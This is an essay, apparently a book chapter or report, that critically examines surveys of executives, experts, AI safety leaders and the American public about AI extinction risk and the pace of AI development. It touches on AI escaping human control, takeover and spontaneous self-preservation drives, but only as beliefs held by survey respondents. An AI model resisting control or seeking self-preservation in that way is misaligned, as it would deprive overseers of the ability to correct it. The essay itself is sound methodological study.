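Executives can answer some other questions only partly from their own knowledge. In June 2025, Sonnenfeld's institute polled chief executives at a summit of more than 150 business leaders, and 60% didn't think hype had led to overinvestment in AI, according to Fortune (2025). They knew what their own companies had spent, but whether the whole economy had spent too much depended on future profits that none of them could observe. Many were also, in effect, being asked to judge their own investment decisions.

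IBM's surveys allow a rough check of executives' foresight. In 2024, 49% of chief executives expected generative AI to be their company's main source of growth by 2026. When IBM polled 2,000 chief executives in early 2026, 10% said that advanced AI was primarily driving growth (Business Today, 2026). The respondents may have differed and the wording changed a little, but that probably doesn't explain the 39-point gap. The IBM executives were forecasting their own companies' results two years ahead, whereas the Yale executives were judging how systems that didn't exist yet might behave over ten years, a subject on which the head of a soft-drinks company has no special information. The IBM result doesn't show that the Yale executives exaggerated the danger, because people who are too optimistic about sales could just as easily be too optimistic about the risk of extinction.

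When most chief executives answer a question about extinction, they are reporting an opinion they picked up from advisers, colleagues and the news. Heads of AI companies differ because they see unreleased models and often make forecasts that others can later score.

The poll still shows that by mid-2023, some people who ran large companies were willing to say, at least anonymously, that AI could destroy humanity. But like a list of signatures, it can't show how common that view was among chief executives.

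### Specialists invited by reputation

An organiser who wants better-informed answers can invite specialists instead. There is usually no list of everyone who understands a subject, so the organiser picks people with a suitable reputation and perhaps asks them to suggest others. The resulting list depends on whom the organiser knows, so nobody else could rebuild it, and a second think tank would invite different people. Grace and colleagues used a list that others could rebuild from the author names that conferences publish.

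The Pew Research Center and Elon University used this method in the summer of 2018. For *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) started with experts from their earlier internet studies, including people who had made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s. They added AI researchers, business leaders, officials and campaigners, and encouraged everyone to share the link. According to Elon University's *Survey X* (2018), more than 10,000 people were invited. There were 979 respondents, so the response rate was below 10%, and slightly lower if people who got the link from someone else are excluded.

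Only about half of the respondents described their background. Of those, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists, 13% were futurists or consultants, and 8% were technology developers or administrators. The respondents were well informed, but many were experts on the internet rather than on AI.

The main question was whether advancing AI would leave most people better off by 2030, and 63% said it would. The other 37% said AI would reduce human autonomy so much that most people would not be better off. Neither answer suited someone who expected AI to make little difference. One professor expected "minimal impact" for most people and so chose the negative answer. An unknown share of the 37% may also have expected little effect from AI rather than harm.

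Anderson and colleagues called the exercise a non-scientific canvassing and warned that the results were "not projectable to any population" beyond the people who took part. The written explanations are more useful than the percentages, because a reader can judge an argument about surveillance or job losses on its merits without knowing how many other people would have made it. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) describes how Elon University later combined a canvass of experts with a poll of the American public, using a panel that Ipsos had recruited at random. Pew used a more clearly defined group of AI experts in 2024.

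The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, emailed a survey to its members and a network of partner institutes between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, 237 of them complete, but do not say how many people were invited. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. While 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% said the same of the technical side of AI.

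More than 80% of the respondents expected international rules on AI to be fragmented in 2035. They split over who would be able to build the most advanced systems, with 46% expecting only a few actors and 54% expecting dozens. The split depended heavily on age. Few actors was the forecast of 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32% of those who were 65 or older. If the oldest group had made up a fifth of the sample and the two younger groups two-fifths each, the result would have been

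0.4 × 61 + 0.4 × 53 + 0.2 × 32 = 52%

and the majority would have changed sides. There is no correct age mix to weight towards, because nobody has defined the population of foreign policy experts. The 80% on fragmented rules is probably sturdier, both because it is further from half and because treaties are something these people know about. The survey is reasonable evidence of what America's foreign policy establishment expects, and poor evidence on the technology.

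The third case is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, which had support from the Future of Life Institute. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes. They received 111 complete responses, a response rate of 32%, which is about twice that of Grace and colleagues. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who already thought AI was an important policy issue.

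Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was little consensus. Yet a majority put the chance of extinction from AI in the next fifty years below 1%, well under the researchers' 5%, although the questions differed. Most respondents must have understood loss of control as something much milder than extinction. The Hugging Face hack came to light just after the survey closed, and a respondent thinking of that sort of event could say the forecast came true within days, while someone thinking of a permanent takeover would disagree. The 33% median combines answers based on both interpretations.

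IST's respondents are better placed to judge the government they worked for. When asked about the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 59% chose slow response, which many of them have probably seen first-hand. And 96% said only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons, a view that matters because they may advise on that policy.

Invitation may also be the only practical way to reach such people. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who helped write the report, says in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that her organisation had found this group very hard to reach. There is no public list of former intelligence officials to sample from. An unrepresentative survey of them is better than none if readers remember how IST found them.

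### How the results changed in the retelling

The executives in the Yale poll had agreed only that AI has the "potential" to destroy humanity, but headlines often did not make this clear. Egan's headline kept "could". Gizmodo changed it to "will", which implies near certainty, in its headline and first sentence, then went back to "could" further down.

The Express Tribune's short article *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) contains several errors. The headline changed 42% to 42 people, the line beneath it called them a "vast majority", and the opening sentence said they believed that AI "will destroy humanity". A few lines later, the article correctly reported that 58% did not expect this. It also described the respondents as a diverse cross-section of Fortune 500 companies, as Futurism had. Egan had mentioned only a cross-section of business, and the reference to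 the Fortune 500 makes the summit guests sound like a sample of America's largest firms. Even Taylor's more careful article had "Almost half of CEOs fear" in its headline, as if the poll covered chief executives in general.

Coverage of the Pew and Elon canvass was a little better. Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, led with the 37% but also gave the 63%. The article called the respondents "AI experts" and left out the warning about the sample. It also said that the 37% expected people to be worse off, when they had only said that most people would not be better off, so it in effect counted a professor who expected minimal impact among the worried experts.

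Journalists weren't responsible for the distortions in the two surveys from 2026. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal put the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing" above their own results. Part of their evidence was that only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. The question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was how well institutions would have kept pace by 2035, so the answers were forecasts, not judgments of the present. Most respondents may well have thought that institutions were already failing, but this question didn't measure that. At most 243 of the 362 respondents answered it, since 119 had stopped after the first two sections.

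Brandt and Segal also wrote that more than 70% of respondents considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. But the survey question was how much each of seven events would shift respondents' forecasts if it happened. A respondent could think an accident would bring countries together and still consider other triggers more likely.

According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at IST's launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. The median estimate in her report was 33%, so at least half of the respondents thought AI would probably stay under control. In the report's foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan wrote that a sample of over 100 was meant to keep the results from leaning too far either way, but a larger sample drawn from the same contacts would be just as skewed.

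They also wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority was 34 of the 56 people (61%) who gave a definite answer about both the risk and their limit, or 31% of all 111 respondents. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, such as 1% to 5%, so their estimate of the risk may have been below their limit. Only 25 of the 56 (45%) clearly put the risk above their limit.

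## People already interested in the risk: a Harvard audience and a meeting of AI safety leaders

The head of a soft-drinks company may never have read an argument about AI and extinction. A survey organiser who wants better-informed answers could ask people who have taken an interest in the question, but they tend to give much higher estimates of the risk. It's hard to tell whether they are more worried because of what they have learned or because of whatever made them interested.

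On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a lecture at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

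Kestin and Soares asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Respondents chose one of seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The question drew 129 answers before the event and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Only 25 of the 89 were students, academics or university staff, while about half had jobs outside academia and 13 were retired.

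Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% bin, and the mean was 50.5% if each answer counts as the midpoint of its bin. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80% bin and the mean was 56.9%. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound bigger than it was, because with these bins a median near the middle can only move in steps of 20 points. The rise of about six points in the mean is a better summary, since 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same bin, 29 moved up and six moved down.

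People who were newer to the subject moved more. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the arguments, nine moved up, none moved down, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move up or down. This is good evidence that the evening changed some answers, but it has no bearing on whether the new answers were better. Some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after an hour with a plainly worried author. If people who disliked the talk were less likely to fill in the second survey, the measured rise is too large.

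### Why the audience was more worried than researchers

AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a nearly identical question in 2023. Kestin and Soares suggest five reasons for the gap: the audience was self-selected, it came from a different population, the question had an extra clause, the answers were grouped into ranges, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Their data can limit how much of the gap some of these reasons explain, but can't fully separate their effects.

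The bins are the easiest to check. If everyone's true answer was at the very bottom of the bin they chose, the mean would fall by at most 10 points, to about 40%, so rounding can't explain most of a 34-point gap. But bins can also change what people answer, and the data can't show how often that happened. Researchers typed in their own numbers, while Kestin and Soares offered a middle bin labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea.

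The extra clause told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could give a higher answer with this clause than without it. If q is the chance that companies do proceed unimpeded, then

overall risk = q × (risk if unimpeded) + (1 − q) × (risk if impeded)

If outside intervention would remove the risk completely, q would have to be 16.2 / 50.5, or about 32%, for the clause alone to raise the mean from 16.2% to 50.5%. The audience would have to think that governments will probably step in and that this will make AI perfectly safe. Few people who worry about AI are that confident in governments, so the clause probably explains only part of the gap.

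Kestin and Soares also asked, without the clause or the percentage bins, whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. With the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, so the audience was unusual.

The remaining possible explanations are self-selection, population and time. Kestin and Soares polled one audience once, so they can't say how the same people would have answered in 2023, or how AI researchers would have answered in March 2026. They found no significant difference between people in academia and everyone else, but one group had only 25 people, so they could have missed a fairly large difference. The low figure for undergraduates suggests that a connection with Harvard doesn't explain much.

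Self-selection is probably the largest of the three, although no figure in the survey isolates it. Prior familiarity with the arguments did not predict the estimates people gave before the talk, but everyone in the room had chosen to come. Someone who has read nothing about AI risk but still spends an evening at a talk about a book with that title is probably more worried than most people who have read nothing. The survey therefore can't show whether reading about AI risk makes people more worried. A researcher would also need answers from people who stayed at home.

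The high response rate to the first survey doesn't correct for selection, because people had already selected themselves by deciding whether to attend. About 72% of the people in the room answered, nearly five times the rate Grace and colleagues got from researchers.

### A meeting of AI safety leaders

The attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security knew far more about the subject. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can, runs this small private meeting for people it considers leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and other existential risks. It surveyed them in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

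The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people chose 70% or more.

These estimates are lower than the Harvard audience's, so the people who work on the risk seem to have been less pessimistic than people who came to hear about it. The comparison is rough because the summit question had a deadline and respondents weren't told to assume that companies would be left alone. The question also didn't mention AI, so nuclear war and pandemics counted too. One respondent said that most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

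Respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different probabilities.

The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. About 22% of respondents gave a date by 2030 and 73% gave one by 2035. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work, which needs robots. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

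These respondents' worry is unsurprising, since people who think the risk is one in a thousand rarely spend their careers on it. People who think AGI is a century away also have less reason to start now, so the respondents' forecasts of when it will arrive are probably skewed too. A made-up example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments carefully, and 100 conclude that the risk is 50% while 900 conclude that it is 1%. Their average estimate is 5.9%. If 60 of the worried people and nine of the others then take jobs in AI safety, a perfect survey of the field will give an average of 44%.

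A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and had then reported their beliefs as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers accepted part of the criticism but replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views varied widely. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, which supports the last point.

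The survey is better evidence of what this group wants to do. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On balance, the group slightly favoured spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, which would be odd if they were exaggerating that danger to attract money. But some may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause meant less for another.

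### Whether familiarity is a kind of expertise

Because of self-selection, agreement among AI safety researchers isn't strong evidence that they are right, though self-selection doesn't show that they are wrong either. Most people who know the homeopathic literature well are homeopaths, and most people who know the immunology literature well believe in vaccines, but only the second group is right.

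Surveying people with no prior interest in the risk is also a problem, because AI researchers who have never encountered the arguments for it may be in no position to reject them. They may answer based on films or how today's systems behave. Field tried to measure how common this is by surveying 111 AI experts, approaching conference authors, about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also paid for the study. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, so the respondents may know more about it than their colleagues.

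The 21% in Field's abstract is really the share who said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it. But about 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. So at least 14% of respondents seem to have accepted roughly the right idea without knowing much about the term. People can also know the term well and think the argument behind it is bad.

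Field asked respondents to rate nine statements and found two clusters of answers that went together. In the first, people saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

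The clusters are less distinct than this suggests. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with a central statement from each cluster. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously. Field's respondents may be spread along a scale, with few at either end, rather than divided into two camps.

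Familiarity was also a weak predictor of belief, although Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. The largest of the 15 correlations between familiarity with safety concepts and the main beliefs was −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that we can always turn AI off. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in that answer (0.30 squared). It had almost no correlation with whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned. Even if the whole correlation were causal, most of the disagreement would probably have remained if every sceptic in the sample had learned the concepts.

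### Telling learning from prior sympathy

Field tried to test whether knowledge causes concern by giving the arguments to people who hadn't gone looking for them. Three of the randomly assigned passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large and very quick effect.

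Vael Gates spent more time on each person, interviewing 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and putting the standard arguments to them. Nearly all were picked at random from people who had submitted papers to two large conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that those who had already heard of AI safety were a little more sympathetic to the arguments. They may have learned from what they had heard, or they may have been sympathetic already. The interviews may also have had more lasting effects on researchers who were new to the subject, just as the Harvard talk apparently affected newcomers more in the short run. This is some evidence of learning, but newcomers may be easier to persuade whether or not the argument is good, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who discussed something else.

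Sceptics who have studied the arguments are more informative, because ignorance can't explain their views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts) argued for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

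The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller and more intensive version that the organisers tried next. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates.

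By then each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so better teaching, Field's remedy, would probably not have persuaded these sceptics. But neither group was typical of people who have thought about AI. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, who are presumably harder to persuade than the average AI researcher. They had also found the worried participants through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

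Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics gave more to the fact that the world usually changes slowly. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. It also fits people who sincerely believe that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than humans, since they would have no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next few years.

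A better test would start with people who hadn't chosen the subject. A university could randomly assign several hundred machine-learning students to a course on AI risk or to one on something else, record their opinions beforehand, teach the best objections along with the arguments, and survey the students again a year later. If learning causes concern, even students who began as sceptics should become more worried, but if prior sympathy matters more, the course should mostly affect those who were already inclined to worry. Even a large effect on the sceptics would show only that the arguments persuade people who understand them, not that the arguments are correct, since a good enough lecturer can persuade students of a mistaken theory.

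## A poll of the general public: AP-NORC, October 2026

The Associated Press, a news agency, and the research institute NORC published a poll on October 8, 2026, of American adults selected mostly at random. By contrast, the people at the Harvard lecture chose to come, and Yale chose the executives it surveyed. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of the poll's 2,140 respondents thought AI was developing too quickly in the US and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The Associated Press story, which Fortune ran as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), adds that 27% thought the pace was "about right". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

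Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) thought AI was moving too fast. About as many respondents prioritized protecting workers as prioritized human control. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

### How 2,140 people can represent the country

The respondents belong to AmeriSpeak, a panel of people NORC invited at random. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), written for the panel's July survey, describes how NORC recruits them. NORC draws households from a list that covers about 97% of the US household population, and contacts them by post, email and phone, and in person. The list misses some people, such as those whose only address is a post office box. For each survey, NORC draws panel members at random and pays them a little to answer online or by phone.

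This makes the poll a probability sample, which justifies reporting a margin of error, in this case 2.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of 2.1 points. The reported margin is wider mainly because of weighting, which reduces the sample's precision to about that of a simple random sample of 1,140.

Hardly any of these people are experts on AI, but they don't have to be, because the poll is about what Americans want. The sample has to represent the public, and a random sample of adults should include about the right number of truck drivers, nurses and people who have never used a chatbot.

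The poll's main weakness is non-response. In July, about 24.9% of the households that NORC approached joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members it invited completed the survey. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%, half of what Grace and colleagues got from AI researchers. If the September rate was similar, "too fast" would be a minority view among everyone NORC approached only if fewer than 49% of the non-respondents held it, compared with 64% of the respondents.

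A gap of 15 points is possible but seems unlikely. People joined AmeriSpeak to answer surveys on many subjects, and the July questions were part of a larger survey that covered other topics too. Someone very worried about AI had little more reason than anyone else to join the panel, but would have had a strong reason to attend the Harvard lecture. People who refuse surveys may be less trusting than average, but distrustful people probably aren't more in favor of fast AI development. AP-NORC also weights by age, sex, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, which corrects for some of the differences between respondents and the public.

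### Whether people had an opinion before the question

A perfect sample can still produce meaningless answers if people make them up on the spot. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, a term from Philip Converse. University of Michigan interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse reported in 1964 that only about 13 in 20 took the same side of a typical issue in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin.

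Suppose that a share s of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random between two sides. Then

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

With 13 in 20, or 65%, s is 30%, so on this model seven in ten people had no real opinion. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern, because someone with a settled but moderate view may land on either side of a badly worded question. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later took a position in between, arguing that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first. Someone who has just read about a new cancer drug and someone who has just lost a job to software may therefore give different answers about AI this week and swap them next month.

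Survey respondents sometimes invent opinions. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the share fell to around a tenth or less. Many of those who answered probably guessed what the act might be about from its name, or didn't want to look ignorant.

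A "don't know" option can therefore change a poll's results a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies were trying to use AI to give themselves more power, and 78% said yes and 22% said no. The answers add up to 100%, so everyone counted gave a view on the companies' motives, though few of them can know much about those motives. Some would surely have chosen "not sure" if it had been offered.

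On the pace of AI, though, such an option seems to matter less than one might expect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Still, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. The other answers were lower, at 19% for "about right" and 2% for "too slowly", compared with 27% and 8% in the AP-NORC poll. People without an opinion may tend to choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. The comparison isn't clean, because the polls were seven months apart, and a real rise in worry could have hidden a fall caused by the format.

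Eight percent of respondents chose "too slow", so if guessers picked each of the three answers equally often, they made up at most 24% of the sample. At that maximum, about 74% of the remaining respondents thought AI was moving too fast. But guessers may have picked "too fast" more often because it sounds prudent.

### What people take "AI" to mean

People can also hold a firm opinion about something other than what the pollster meant. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They showed each respondent one of four terms at random (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of several products used it. Most people thought that virtual assistants, driverless cars and social robots used AI. Most also wrongly thought that Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging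 and Netflix's recommendations did not.

Zhang and Dafoe also varied other wordings at random. They asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated over 10, 20 or 50 years, depending on the respondent. Respondents given longer periods did not expect more disruption. A considered forecast should probably change when the period is five times as long, so it seems many respondents were expressing a general feeling about machines and jobs. In another question, 82% agreed that AI, robots or both, depending on the version they saw, needed careful management.

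That survey came out almost four years before ChatGPT, and far more Americans have used AI since. But the term "AI" still covers many different things. A truck driver the Associated Press interviewed in 2026 was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job, and also brought up the *Terminator* films. Both worries fit the answer "too fast". "Human control" is at least as vague, since it could mean a doctor checking a diagnosis, having a human boss, or preventing an AI takeover. The 8 in 10 who want the government to ensure human control don't all want the same policy, and some may not want any policy Congress is considering.

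### Slowing AI, stopping it and banning it

Even when people have real opinions, two sound polls can appear to contradict each other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In November, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) described a survey of just over 2,000 adults by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats. Of those surveyed, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

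A poll from June suggests that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered, which is a simpler explanation than Americans changing their minds in two months. The AI Policy Institute, an American group founded in 2023 to turn public concern about AI into regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). One option was a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was "no regulation", but an almost identically worded ban was chosen by only 21% when the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", which would make companies build in protections against extreme risks.

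So at least 42% of these voters wanted a ban in one question but not in the other. Their answers were consistent, since someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would give both. The third pairing fits that order too, with guardrails beating no regulation by 78% to 8%. The Blue Rose button resembles the question without guardrails, because a respondent who wants AI to slow down can only push it or let AI carry on as it is. If CBS News let people choose slowing as well as stopping, much of the support for stopping would have moved to slowing.

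The button also presumably applies to everyone at once, including China, and nobody has to write a treaty or inspect a data centre. A person could sensibly push it and still vote against a real American ban that other countries might ignore.

Several other pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Scott Rasmussen's poll, published by Napolitan News Service (2026), mentioned China in its question.

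| Poll | More cautious option | Less cautious option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs: 77% | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes along the way: 23% | None reported |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | More government oversight, even if progress is slower: 54% | Faster progress, even with less oversight: 23% | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk: 43% | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk: 33% | 23% |
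| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI: 63% | No regulation: 17% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI: 21% | Regulatory guardrails: 66% | 13% |
| Blue Rose Research, as Teslo reports, 2026 | Push a button to stop AI from advancing: 58% | Not push it, or no clear answer: 42% | Included in the 42% |

The "cautious" share ranges from 21% to 77%, but the lowest and highest figures come from questions about quite different things. Reporting either one as the share of Americans who want AI to slow down would be misleading.

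### How much the sponsor matters

The table gives only limited support to readers' frequent suspicion that campaign groups' polls produce the answers the groups want. Demand Progress wants more oversight, yet its poll found 54% for caution, compared with 77% in the Axios poll. Both found 23% for speed. Demand Progress let people say they were unsure, and if Axios had done the same, its majority would probably have been smaller. The AI Policy Institute's two results for a ban had the same sponsor and sample, so neither can explain the gap between them.

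A better test is to compare the results different sponsors got from similar questions at about the same time. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, and 56% were more concerned. Pew Research Center (2026), which doesn't campaign on AI, asked a similar question later that month, and 52% were more concerned than excited. The institute's questionnaire mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks well before this question, which might have been expected to raise concern more than it did. The four-point difference is about what chance alone could produce.

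The two polls differ more on excitement, which was 18% in the institute's poll and 9% in Pew Research Center's. Pew offered the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while the institute offered degrees of excitement and concern with a neutral point between them. Someone slightly more excited than worried would probably pick "somewhat excited" in the institute's poll and "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's.

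Sponsors have more influence through the questions they choose. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 82% agreed. The institute gave no argument against the statement, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, especially when they haven't thought about it. Support was lower on questions that included the critics' case, such as those on government safety testing (59%) and shared international standards (55%). The institute also asked people whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% did. Someone who thinks the risk is small but still wants Congress to look into it had no accurate answer.

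Demand Progress's question about liability was more loaded, because its option of protecting AI companies from lawsuits used the example of an AI helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Only 20% chose that option, though even that share is a little surprising given the example.

Sponsors also decide how to describe the results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims in a chart heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but its own figures elsewhere show 61% of Republicans for government-led standards and 49% for international ones. The report also calls partisan differences negligible and gives the widest as 11 points, but when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. To the institute's credit, it published the wordings and tables that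 make these mistakes easy to find, along with the 21% result, which is unfavorable to campaigners for a ban.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) presents its figures as part of an argument. One slide reports that 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries "in a tinderbox economy". The worry may well be that common, but the description of the economy is the firm's own.

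### Careless respondents and AI respondents

The AI Policy Institute recruited the voters it surveyed through Cint, a marketplace for opt-in panels. YouGov, which conducts polls for CBS News, also uses an opt-in panel, as YouGov (2026) states in the method for another of its polls. Panel members are paid per survey, so they have a reason to finish quickly, and some click through without reading.

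Careless answers hardly affect common opinions but can greatly inflate rare ones. Suppose 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. An opinion that 64% of the others hold will appear to have 62.6% support. One that 1% hold will appear to have

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

or nearly six times its true support. Pew researchers found real cases of this, which they described in 2024. In an opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. A different opt-in poll had found that 20% of under-30s agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the statement to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Any headline that says a small minority of the public wants something shocking from AI, such as human extinction, deserves suspicion if it comes from an opt-in panel.

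Bad answers seem to be most common among people who say they are young, which may explain why two polls on AI conflict. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. The difference may be real, because the AP-NORC question was about the pace of AI, and a student could enjoy using AI and still think it is moving too fast for the job market. But random clicking would also have lowered the institute's figure for young voters, since only two of its six answers counted as concern.

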